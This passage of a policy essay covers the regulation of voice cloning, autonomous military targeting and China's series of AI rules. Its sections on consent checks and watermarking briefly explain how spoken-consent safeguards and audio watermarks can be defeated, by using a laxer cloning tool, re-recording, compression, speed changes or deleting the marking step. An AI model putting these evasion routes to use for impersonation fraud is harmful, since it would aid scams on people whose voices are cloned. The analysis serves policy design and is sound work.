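This kind of ban suits machine translation badly. Unlike a nude image, which a filter can recognise, a dangerous translation can be recognised only by comparing it with the original. A rule could not define the dangerous output by its content alone, so the American approach of requiring a review where the stakes are high makes more sense.

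## Choosing who must act: toolmakers, users, platforms

The EU's ban on intimate images mainly binds the companies that provide the software. A voice-cloning law could do the same, but it could also bind the people who use the tool or the companies that carry the audio. A fraudster who rings a grandfather in his granddaughter's cloned voice needs cloning software and a phone network. One who clones a film star's voice to advertise a fake investment fund needs the software and a social network. In both cases, the listener must decide whether to believe the voice. A duty on any one of these parties would stop some fraud, miss the rest, and burden people who have done nothing wrong.

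### Toolmakers

A cloning company is easier to find than a fraudster, since it has a website and paying customers. It also receives the voice sample before any fraud, so it could check whether the speaker agreed to be cloned. In March 2025 the American non-profit product tester Consumer Reports examined six cloning products. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the companies had not taken basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

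Consumer Reports testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or similar assurance that the testers had the legal right to do so, according to IT Brew (2025). Someone had used ElevenLabs' software to make the fake Biden recording 14 months earlier. Descript's protections were somewhat better, since it required the testers to read out and record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports thought people could easily get around this. Resemble AI's protections were also somewhat better than a tick-box, but not reliable. The products may have changed since, so a regulator should repeat the test before relying on it.

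A fraudster can get around a spoken consent check by having a laxer product read the statement in the victim's voice. Asking for a random sentence defeats a recording made in advance, but a second cloning tool can speak any sentence on demand. A company's check is therefore only as good as the weakest tool available to the fraudster, and a legal duty to check would have to cover every commercial product to achieve much. It would still miss software that people download and run themselves, and an organised gang needs only one member who can install it. Compulsory checks would do more against opportunists, such as someone who wants to fake a recording of a former partner and will give up if the website refuses.

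Most customers can read a sentence aloud in less than a minute, but the burden falls on people who can't, including patients who have lost their speech and want software that sounds like them. A rule could let a clinician confirm the patient's identity instead.

Consumer Reports argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law, so regulators may not need a new law to begin. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, which Paubox describes as ongoing, two voice actors allege that the toolmaker Lovo used their voices in its speech product without permission. Because the complaint is about Lovo's own copying, a win for the actors wouldn't necessarily make the company responsible for what its customers copy.

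### A right in one's own voice

Fraud law and the FCC's ruling on AI calls don't help much if nobody can find the caller. Lawmakers have tried to help by letting people sue when their voices are cloned, but this is more useful against people who publish a clone than against people who use one in phone calls.

Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security) protects a person's voice whether the sound is a recording or a simulation. People who knowingly publish an unauthorised copy are liable, and so are people who distribute software whose main purpose is to make such copies. Record labels can also enforce the rights of artists under contract to them.

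The NO FAKES bill, S. 4591, would create a similar right across the United States. The May 2026 version was the bill's fourth appearance in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The substitute text in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) gives everyone the right to authorise a "digital replica" of their voice or appearance. A replica has to be new, computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person. When the person dies, the right passes to their heirs for ten years. The heirs can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they keep using the voice or likeness publicly.

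Under the bill, living people could not sell the right, but they could license it for up to ten years in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For children, the limit would be five years and a court would have to approve the licence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, thinks this protects performers too weakly because a film studio or record label could still end up controlling their likeness (Complete Music Update, 2026). The concern is reasonable, because a new singer has little bargaining power and the bill lets replicas made under a licence stay in use after the licence expires.

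The bill would make people liable for publicly distributing an unauthorised replica if they knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was unauthorised. An individual would owe at least $5,000 per work. Labelling the voice as AI-generated would not be a defence.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and one of the bill's sponsors, has presented it as a tool against online scams. It would help with the fake film star advertisement, because that is public. But the liability clause concerns public display and distribution, so it probably doesn't cover a call to one grandfather.

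The bill also places few duties on toolmakers. A product would be unlawful if its main purpose or only significant commercial use is to make unauthorised replicas of a "specifically identified individual", or if it is marketed for that use. A service that clones whatever voice the customer uploads doesn't obviously fit that description, and toolmakers outside it would not be liable for replicas that their customers publish. The four products with tick-boxes could probably continue unchanged. The clause on tools in Tennessee's ELVIS Act looks broader, and Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, explains that the Act would survive. The bill would override future state laws on replicas but keep rights to sue that existed on 2 January 2025.

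### Notice, takedown and the free-speech dispute

Under the bill, platforms would do most of the work. Someone who found an unauthorised copy of their voice could send a notice, and the platform would have to remove the material as soon as "technologically and practically feasible" to keep its protection from liability. Sites that consist mainly of users' uploads would also have to remove later uploads with the same digital fingerprint. The platform would choose the fingerprinting method, which could be a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the code, so trimming half a second off the clip would avoid a match. Methods that compare the sound itself are harder to evade, but the bill doesn't require them.

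The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that four senators, one Democrat and three Republicans, raised concerns, mostly about free speech. Mullin (2026), writing for the EFF in *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, also objects on free-speech grounds. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, said the bill gives platforms a financial reason "to aggressively over-remove lawful content".

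The bill's damages support NetChoice's point. A platform that has tried in good faith to comply would still owe at least $25,000 for each unauthorised work that it wrongly left up. Suppose it earns $10 from a comedy sketch in a politician's cloned voice, and then receives a notice. Leaving the sketch up makes sense only if

probability of losing in court × $25,000 < $10

The probability would have to be below one in 2,500, and no lawyer could be that sure about a parody. Platforms that made no good-faith effort would face up to $750,000 per work.

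Supporters can point to the bill's exceptions for news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, none of which applies to sexually explicit replicas. Chris Coons, the Democratic senator who sponsored the bill, called it a "real compromise". The 2026 version also added a way to contest a removal, and anyone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000.

Courts would probably decide lawsuits correctly under these protections, but few disputes over a sketch would reach court. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably believed the material wasn't a digital replica. That limit doesn't help a platform that is unsure whether the parody exception covers a sketch, because a parody in a cloned voice is still a replica.

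Contesting a removal is also much harder than asking for one. The complainant can sign electronically, but the person who posted the sketch needs a physical signature witnessed by a notary. The Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) criticises this requirement because American copyright law accepts an electronic signature. The poster must also supply an address and telephone number, which the platform passes to the complainant, so an anonymous satirist would have to reveal his identity and address to the politician. Donaldson writes that the platform then restores the material if nobody sues within 14 days, but the Act's text only sets conditions for a provider that "opts to replace" it. If a sketch were removed in the last week of an election campaign, a 14-day wait would keep it offline until after the vote.

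An amendment could fix much of this by accepting electronic signatures, keeping the poster's address from the complainant unless a court orders otherwise, and extending the limit on damages to platforms that reasonably believed an exception applied.

OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok are among the bill's industry supporters, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The bill would give them clear rules and protect them from liability if they followed those rules, so their support is little evidence of whether it would harm satirists.

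On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who had voted for it in committee, objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that his concerns included satire from sites such as The Onion. Coons replied that the bill was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill since, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

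### The 48-hour duty on platforms

Cruz pointed out that his own bill, the Take It Down Act, had become law. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images and duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) describes this removal duty as covering websites and apps that provide a forum for users' content, with penalties of $53,088 per violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the duty.

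The Act's main strength is probably its fixed deadline, which is easier to check than "as soon as feasible". But the 48 hours start when the victim complains. By the time she discovers the image, other people may have saved it and posted it on sites that ignore American law.

Before the Take It Down Act's compliance deadline, the FTC wrote to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X to remind them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). After the deadline, it first sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. According to the FTC's announcement, these companies gave victims no way to request removal. That gave the agency legal grounds to act, but it did not address the companies' main business of making fake nude images from people's photographs. A nudification site could fix the problem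 by adding a complaint form and honouring the requests it received while continuing to make the images, which the EU's ban on such software would not allow.

The letters did not formally find that anyone had broken the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims how to report platforms that had done nothing after 48 hours. The agency doesn't appear to have announced a formal case yet.

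The Act covers only visual material, so it doesn't help someone whose voice is faked. Copying its two-day deadline into a voice law would be risky. A moderator can see that a picture is a nude, and wrongly removing one usually does limited harm. With a voice clip, the moderator has to work out whether the voice is artificial, whether the speaker agreed and whether the clip is satire, and a wrong removal may suppress political speech. That is hard to do in two days, and the easiest response is to remove every reported clip.

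Strict duties are better suited to advertisements, because a platform takes money for them and chooses who sees them. In September the FTC asked for comments on whether its rule against impersonating businesses and government should address platform advertising, Newsroom America reports. The fake film star would be a good test of such a rule. Platforms could check an advertiser's identity before publishing a celebrity endorsement, which would delay an honest advertiser by little more than a day. Because nobody can take down a call after the grandfather has answered it, the phone network needs its own duties, such as verifying caller ID.

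### Marking the output

Lawmakers can also require a mark in the recording itself, so that software that later handles it can recognise it as artificial. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Jarovsky notes that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

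The simplest mark is metadata, a note stored in the file alongside the sound. It costs almost nothing and can record which product made the clip. But it is lost if somebody plays the clip and records it again, and many apps strip metadata from uploaded files.

A watermark is part of the sound. In a basic version, the software adds a very faint pattern, generated from a secret key, to the audio. To find it, a detector multiplies the recording by the same pattern, point by point, and averages the results. In ordinary speech, the positive and negative products mostly cancel out. In marked speech, a small surplus remains. The surplus stands out more clearly in longer recordings:

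strength of detection ≈ (watermark volume ÷ speech volume) × √(number of sound samples)

If a watermark has 1% of the amplitude of the speech and the recording has 16,000 samples a second, ten seconds of audio gives a signal of 0.01 × √160,000, or 4 standard deviations. Unmarked speech would score that high in only about one in 30,000 clips. One second gives about 1.3, which is too weak to prove anything. Newer watermarks use neural networks to place the pattern where listeners won't notice it, but they are still hard to detect in very short clips.

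The formula also shows how a watermark can be lost. Audio compression discards detail that people can't hear, which is where designers tend to hide the pattern. Telephone networks often cut the higher frequencies, along with any part of the pattern hidden there. Speeding up a clip slightly shifts the recording out of line with the detector's pattern, so the surplus vanishes unless the detector can correct for the change in speed.

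Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) measured these losses in *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI models?* by testing nine watermarking schemes against 22 kinds of attack, including ordinary distortion, re-recording and processing by other AI tools. No scheme withstood all of them. This weakness matters more for catching criminals than for labelling ordinary uploads, because a criminal can look for an attack that works, while most people who share a clip never try to remove the watermark. If the software is openly available, a user may be able to delete the step that adds the watermark.

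China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on both AI providers and platforms. Providers must add a label that people can notice, which for audio can be a spoken notice or a distinctive sound, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and tell users when content is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares that it is, and as suspected AI-generated when the platform finds only other traces of AI. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the noticeable label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

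That record may be more useful to the police than the label is to listeners, because it links a clip to a customer. It also means companies keep files on people who have done nothing wrong. An audible notice is a nuisance in an audiobook and would be intolerable for someone who speaks through a cloned voice all day. The EU's silent mark avoids both problems, but listeners need a detector to find it.

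Neither kind of label helps the grandfather much, because criminals will use unmarked voices and his phone doesn't check for watermarks. If people get used to seeing labels on artificial content, they may also trust an unlabelled fake more than before. Labels are better suited to sorting large amounts of content on platforms and to tracing a clip afterwards.

### Comparing the four points

Against scam calls, the most useful duties are consent checks on commercial tools, caller verification by phone companies, and delays on bank transfers. A right to sue and a takedown procedure are more useful against published clones, because the victim can point to the copy and a platform can remove it. Marking cloned audio is worth requiring where the mark is inaudible and cheap, but no other safeguard should depend on it.

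| Point | Reach | Evasion | Burden on lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmakers: consent checks | Every customer of a commercial cloning service, before any harm | Laxer products, fake consent recordings, downloaded software | A minute for most people; a serious obstacle for those who can't speak unless the rule makes an exception |
| Users: liability to the person copied | Identifiable people who publish a clone | Anonymity, foreign addresses, private calls | Legal risk for satirists and others who rely on exceptions |
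| Platforms: removal after notice | Public copies, including those by anonymous users | Altered copies, other sites, private messages | Wrongful removals, worst for political speech and parody |
| Outputs: marks and labels | Content from compliant tools, wherever someone checks for marks | Re-recording, compression, software without the marking step | Almost none for silent marks; considerable for audible notices |

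## Regulating a capability that governments want: autonomous targeting

Governments buy the targeting software they regulate, whereas an agency that fines a voice-cloning company has no use for the company's product. They do most of this buying and testing in secret. They also expect their enemies to have similar software, so they have little reason to accept limits unless their enemies do too.

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. Governments agree that these rules apply to weapons with AI but disagree on whether they are enough when software chooses the target.

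### From finding a target to using force

People use "AI targeting" for four different functions.

| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Picks out vehicles, buildings or people in drone video, phone records and other data | What the findings mean |
| Recommending | Ranks possible targets and proposes them for attack | Whether to attack each one |
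| Selecting | Chooses which object to attack | The kind of target, the area and the time |
| Using force | Steers the weapon to the target and sets it off | Which target, if a person selected it |

An army can automate any of these without the others. On many drones in Ukraine, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the last stretch, where jamming can cut the radio link. An intelligence system may recommend hundreds of targets without being connected to a weapon. Autonomy doesn't require AI, as The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* points out.

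The main question in Ukraine is whether software has already selected and killed people. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said AI had identified the targets, and added of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." But he was describing his own product, and Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* reported in August 2026 that nobody had confirmed the use of such a weapon against people. Both articles also mention a Russian drone that killed three people in Ukraine that July, possibly in Zaporizhzhia region. Ukrainian experts who examined a wreck think such drones operate on their own as they near the target. That would automate the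 use of force, but it wouldn't show that software chose the victims.

In Gaza, the dispute is about the use of AI to recommend targets. In 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army denied this account, describing the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts verify each target independently.

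The figures for the Iran war are large and poorly sourced. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and that the American military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. The Guardian attributed the hourly figure to other media investigations and gave no source for the first-day figure. Neither figure measures how many targets AI proposed. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, a Pentagon system that includes Anthropic's model Claude, had suggested and ranked targets for the campaign.

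### Bans, limits and human control

Negotiators have three kinds of rule to choose from, and most proposals combine them.

The first is a ban on some systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The case for treating people differently from equipment is that a tank is a lawful target whatever its crew is doing, while a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is not. Software would have to recognise that change in status from a raised hand or a dropped rifle. The case against the ban is that a defender facing an infantry assault may have nobody to spare to aim each drone, and would have to give up a weapon that the attacker keeps.

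The second kind limits the systems that remain legal. The ICRC would confine them to military objectives "by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as a tank or an artillery piece. That would exclude a house or a lorry that becomes a target only because of how somebody is using it. Other limits concern place and duration. An illustrative calculation shows why they matter:

expected false matches = civilian vehicles passing × error rate

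Suppose a drone hunts for armoured vehicles and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a target. Over a road that carries 500 civilian vehicles an hour, it makes a false match every two hours on average, or six in 12 hours. Over a stretch of front where two civilian vehicles pass in an hour, the same software makes an average of 0.024 false matches in 12 hours. A commander can limit where and for how long the drone searches without understanding how the software works, and an investigator can check those limits afterwards against the mission settings. The limits depend on the error rate holding up in the field, where mud, smoke and decoys may raise it.

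The third kind is a standard of human control or judgement. It has the widest support, probably because it is the vaguest. A person might exercise control by approving each strike, setting the area and target type beforehand, or watching the system, ready to stop it.

### An operator with 20 seconds

Suppose the law requires a human to approve every strike, and software sends recommendations at the hourly rate attributed to the American military. The number of people needed is

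reviewers = recommendations per hour × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

| Time for each review | Reviewers needed for 1,000 an hour | What the time allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 1 | Pressing the button |
| 20 seconds | 6 | Checking one fact |
| 10 minutes | 167 | Reading the intelligence and looking for civilians nearby |

All three rows comply with the rule as written, which requires only human approval. If 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lets 10 bad strikes through, and one who catches 10% lets 45 through.

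Reviewers need independent information as well as time. If everything on the screen comes from the software that made the recommendation, ten minutes may help no more than 20 seconds, because nothing there could reveal a mistake. Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and a commander judged by the number of strikes will not welcome refusals.

Defenders of fast approval can fairly reply that the last click may follow days of work by analysts, so timing the click alone understates human involvement. Humans also make targeting mistakes without AI, and AI-assisted targeting should be compared with that record. A ten-minute review would be too slow against an incoming missile, which is why some missile defences already fire without one.

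A regulator could test whether human reviewers really control targeting decisions by planting errors for them to catch. An approval rate of 99% wouldn't show whether they do, since a very good system and a very careless reviewer would both produce one. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice, and a military could similarly mix known false recommendations into a reviewer's queue. A rule might then require a minimum catch rate, a cap on recommendations per reviewer, and some evidence from outside the recommending software. To enforce it, inspectors would need access to classified records, which few parliaments allow.

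### What the UN experts agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. In 2023, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the parties told a group of government experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

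EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition in paragraph 25. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results and without intervention by a human operator. Before the group adopted the definition, its chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read out how to interpret it, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. The definition is based on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected wording based on the purpose of the design.

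An "able to" test for intimate images would have outlawed nearly every image model. The test is much less harmful here, because a weapon that meets the definition isn't illegal, only subject to the other elements. The chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". Drones that an officer sends against one formation his staff have identified apparently fall outside the definition. Drones sent to find any tank in an area fall inside it, because the software decides which tanks to attack.

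Under this definition, the elements for autonomous weapons don't cover a system that only recommends targets, because it can't engage them. This is true however little attention the operator gives each target, even with only 20 seconds to approve it. Most of the uses reported in Gaza and Iran are of this kind. The elements would cover a system that could fire by itself, even if its operators chose to approve each shot.

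The definition may also be too wide. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded a weather station that merely supplies data to a missile battery. The adopted text requires only that they operate together, which the chair thought meant the same thing. Aurel Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, doubts it because any sensor in a modern network might feed any weapon, so armies might have to put ordinary sensors through the legal reviews they conduct for weapons.

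The remaining elements restate that humanitarian law applies and require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with it. They also list ways to reduce risk over a weapon's life and deal with responsibility for its use. In den Bosch presented the elements a week later at the meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and called them a "monumental result". Austria's delegate said there that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been dropped. Panama's delegate regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human control.

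The draft report that the chair circulated in July required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the ICRC urged states to keep all four. In the chair's summary, the only requirement left is that people can understand a weapon's use and its expected effects. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a press report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats cut the words "predictable and reliable" in the final 15 hours. Austria's public complaint supports that timing but does not name anyone. The chair had already dropped another paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing, among other things. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken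 existing duties.

The elements are not binding. Turkey put on record that "must" in the text only reflects each state's existing obligations, and that control need not be direct or constant.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The review conference that met in Geneva from 16 November had to decide what to do with the elements. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties, more than half. Jurist reports that by the middle of the conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

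Under the consensus rule, none of these numbers mattered much. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the week. Most states began by backing a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted it within a year. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, the diplomats' mark for disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed.

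Under the final mandate, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that it did not clearly call for binding rules.

The consensus rule favored the states most willing to leave without an agreement. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Brazilian diplomat who told Politico that supporters of a treaty kept softening their text because they feared leaving without one. Russia could accept having no agreement, so it did not need to concede. Any state will be able to block agreement the same way in 2028. The Guardian reported that the convention had produced no new law on weapons in 30 years, which slightly understates its record, since its parties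 adopted a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003.

Accounts of who was responsible differ:

- **Russia.** Everyone agrees that it did the most to block negotiations. It held up the agenda on the first day, and diplomats told the Guardian that it was filibustering. Løvold heard in the corridors that the head of its delegation claimed to have no instructions that would let him accept negotiations of any kind.
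- **The United States.** It opposed a binding treaty and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold credits it with weakening the text alongside Russia. The Guardian's diplomats said that, unlike Russia, the Americans were looking for a compromise.
- **Israel.** Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026) lists it with Russia and the United States among the states that found the demands premature and excessive. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, carrying a Reuters report, also names all three. None of the accounts describes anything specific that Israel did in the room.

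Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding parts. The Guardian reports that France, Germany and Britain were among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also that European and NATO states were willing to accept a protocol. Their positions may have changed during the talks. One objection is enough to block a treaty, so Russia's settled the matter, and nobody can know whether the United States would have vetoed one on its own.

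The opponents gave different reasons. Russia told the September meeting that existing law fully covers these weapons, that it saw no convincing case for extra restrictions, and that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. It supports human control but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The American delegate stressed unresolved technical questions, such as when an army must review a weapon again after changing its software, and proposed that states share how they apply the law. India worried that a treaty might stigmatise the technology and delay legitimate research.

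Supporters answer that the laws of war address human decisions and leave too much open when software makes the choice. Austria warned that without common rules each country will adopt its own interpretation. The most concrete problem is accountability. Commanders can say they set reasonable limits, and programmers can say they never chose the target, so a civilian may die without any individual having committed a crime. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, argues that current proposals neglect this gap because they concentrate on human control and not on what follows when it is absent.

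Existing law could in principle regulate much of autonomous targeting, since it already prohibits using weapons that can't distinguish civilians from fighters. But the Russian position, which leaves each state to decide what control means, would permit giving an operator only 20 seconds to review a target. It is hard to derive a shared minimum standard of control from old rules that don't mention time, information or workload.

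Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty must now negotiate it outside the CCW. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the ban on cluster munitions, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. States agreed the cluster munitions ban outside the CCW in 2008, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined, and both Russia and Ukraine have fired cluster munitions in their war. A treaty without the main producers might still influence their allies and suppliers. South Africa and India, among others, oppose a separate forum because it could create two sets of rules.

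### National policy

Until a treaty exists, the limits come mostly from each country's own policy. The best-known policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

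The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Some systems are exempt from the review, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden mass attacks. The 2023 version was in force in February 2026, when OpenAI quoted it in describing its contract with the Pentagon. It is departmental policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. Stanciuc reports that in October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. The command will presumably want more of the weapons the directive governs.

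The EU's AI Act is a general framework for most uses of AI, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, national security is the responsibility of member states, and international law is better suited to governing lethal force. The Act does apply if a police force adopts a military system for domestic surveillance. The reasoning for the exemption was sensible when lawmakers wrote it, but it leaves the regulation of autonomous targeting to the negotiations that stalled in November.

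In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI during the same week as the Geneva conference. According to China's account, quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

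The word "involved" is weak because it covers an operator who approves a target every 3.6 seconds. The statement still has some diplomatic value, because each government can now remind the other of it, but it does not require anyone to check.

### A supplier's terms in place of law

The most specific limit on autonomous weapons in the United States in 2026 came from a company, Anthropic. The Pentagon was using its Claude models, and Anthropic sought assurances that the department would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions beyond those in law. When the two sides failed to agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work.

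Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in February that the best current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that selling them for this purpose would endanger soldiers and civilians. He did not oppose such weapons in principle and offered to help make the technology more reliable. On surveillance, he was concerned that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. The company also argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for saying so publicly.

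The government replied that the military already has to obey the law, and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. It also argued that relying on Anthropic's models is a security risk, because Anthropic can influence how they behave and might disapprove of a mission.

Both sides have won in court. In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court accepted the security argument and upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk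 Designation Upheld*, 2026).

The government is right that a company nobody elected is badly placed to write rules for war. A different chief executive could drop the terms or add worse ones. But that is a reason for Congress to write the rules, which it had not done. The security risk of relying on Anthropic is also real, but it applies to any supplier that updates its own models, since an update could change how they behave.

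Contract terms are a weak substitute for law in practice because they bind only one customer of one supplier, and the customer can switch. OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes and limits their role in autonomous weapons only where law or department policy requires human control. That limit could loosen if the department relaxed Directive 3000.09. Suppliers also have little way of checking what happens on classified networks.

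Even Anthropic's stricter terms covered only weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. They did not cover the reported use of Claude in the Iran campaign, which was to suggest and rank targets for people to approve. Congress could regulate both uses by attaching conditions to its funding for targeting software, whoever supplies it. For example, it could require the Pentagon to test the people who approve targets with planted errors and report the results to the armed services committees, in secret if necessary.

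## Running a series of capability rules: China and the US states

A government that regulates one capability at a time soon needs another rule, because new capabilities keep appearing. China has issued a series of such rules since 2022, led by one agency. In the United States each state writes its own, and federal politicians have spent the past year trying to override some of them.

### China's rules from 2022 to 2026

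China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), brought its provisions on recommendation algorithms into force in March 2022. They apply to software that chooses what people see online, sets prices or assigns work. Providers must "vigorously disseminate positive energy", in the Carnegie Endowment's translation, which means promoting material the authorities approve of. They must also avoid price discrimination and avoid giving delivery drivers excessive workloads.

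The same provisions created the algorithm registry. Providers whose services can sway public opinion must file details there, such as the source of their training data and the security risks of the algorithm. These services also need a security assessment, a requirement the CAC introduced in 2018.

The deep synthesis provisions, which contain the consent rule for altered faces and voices, took effect in January 2023. The CAC finished them in late November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They also covered software that answers questions in writing, so China had written a rule for chatbots before most people had used one.

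Even so, the CAC published a draft of another rule less than five months later. The deep synthesis provisions dealt mainly with the software's output, and officials also wanted to impose duties on developers' use of training data. The draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The final Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, only require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. They also exempt services that the public can't use.

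Later rules have been more specialised. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* lists a December 2025 draft on human-like companions, an April 2026 trial guideline on ethics review, and the labelling measures for AI-generated content.

| Rule | Date | Main subject | Parts taken from earlier rules |
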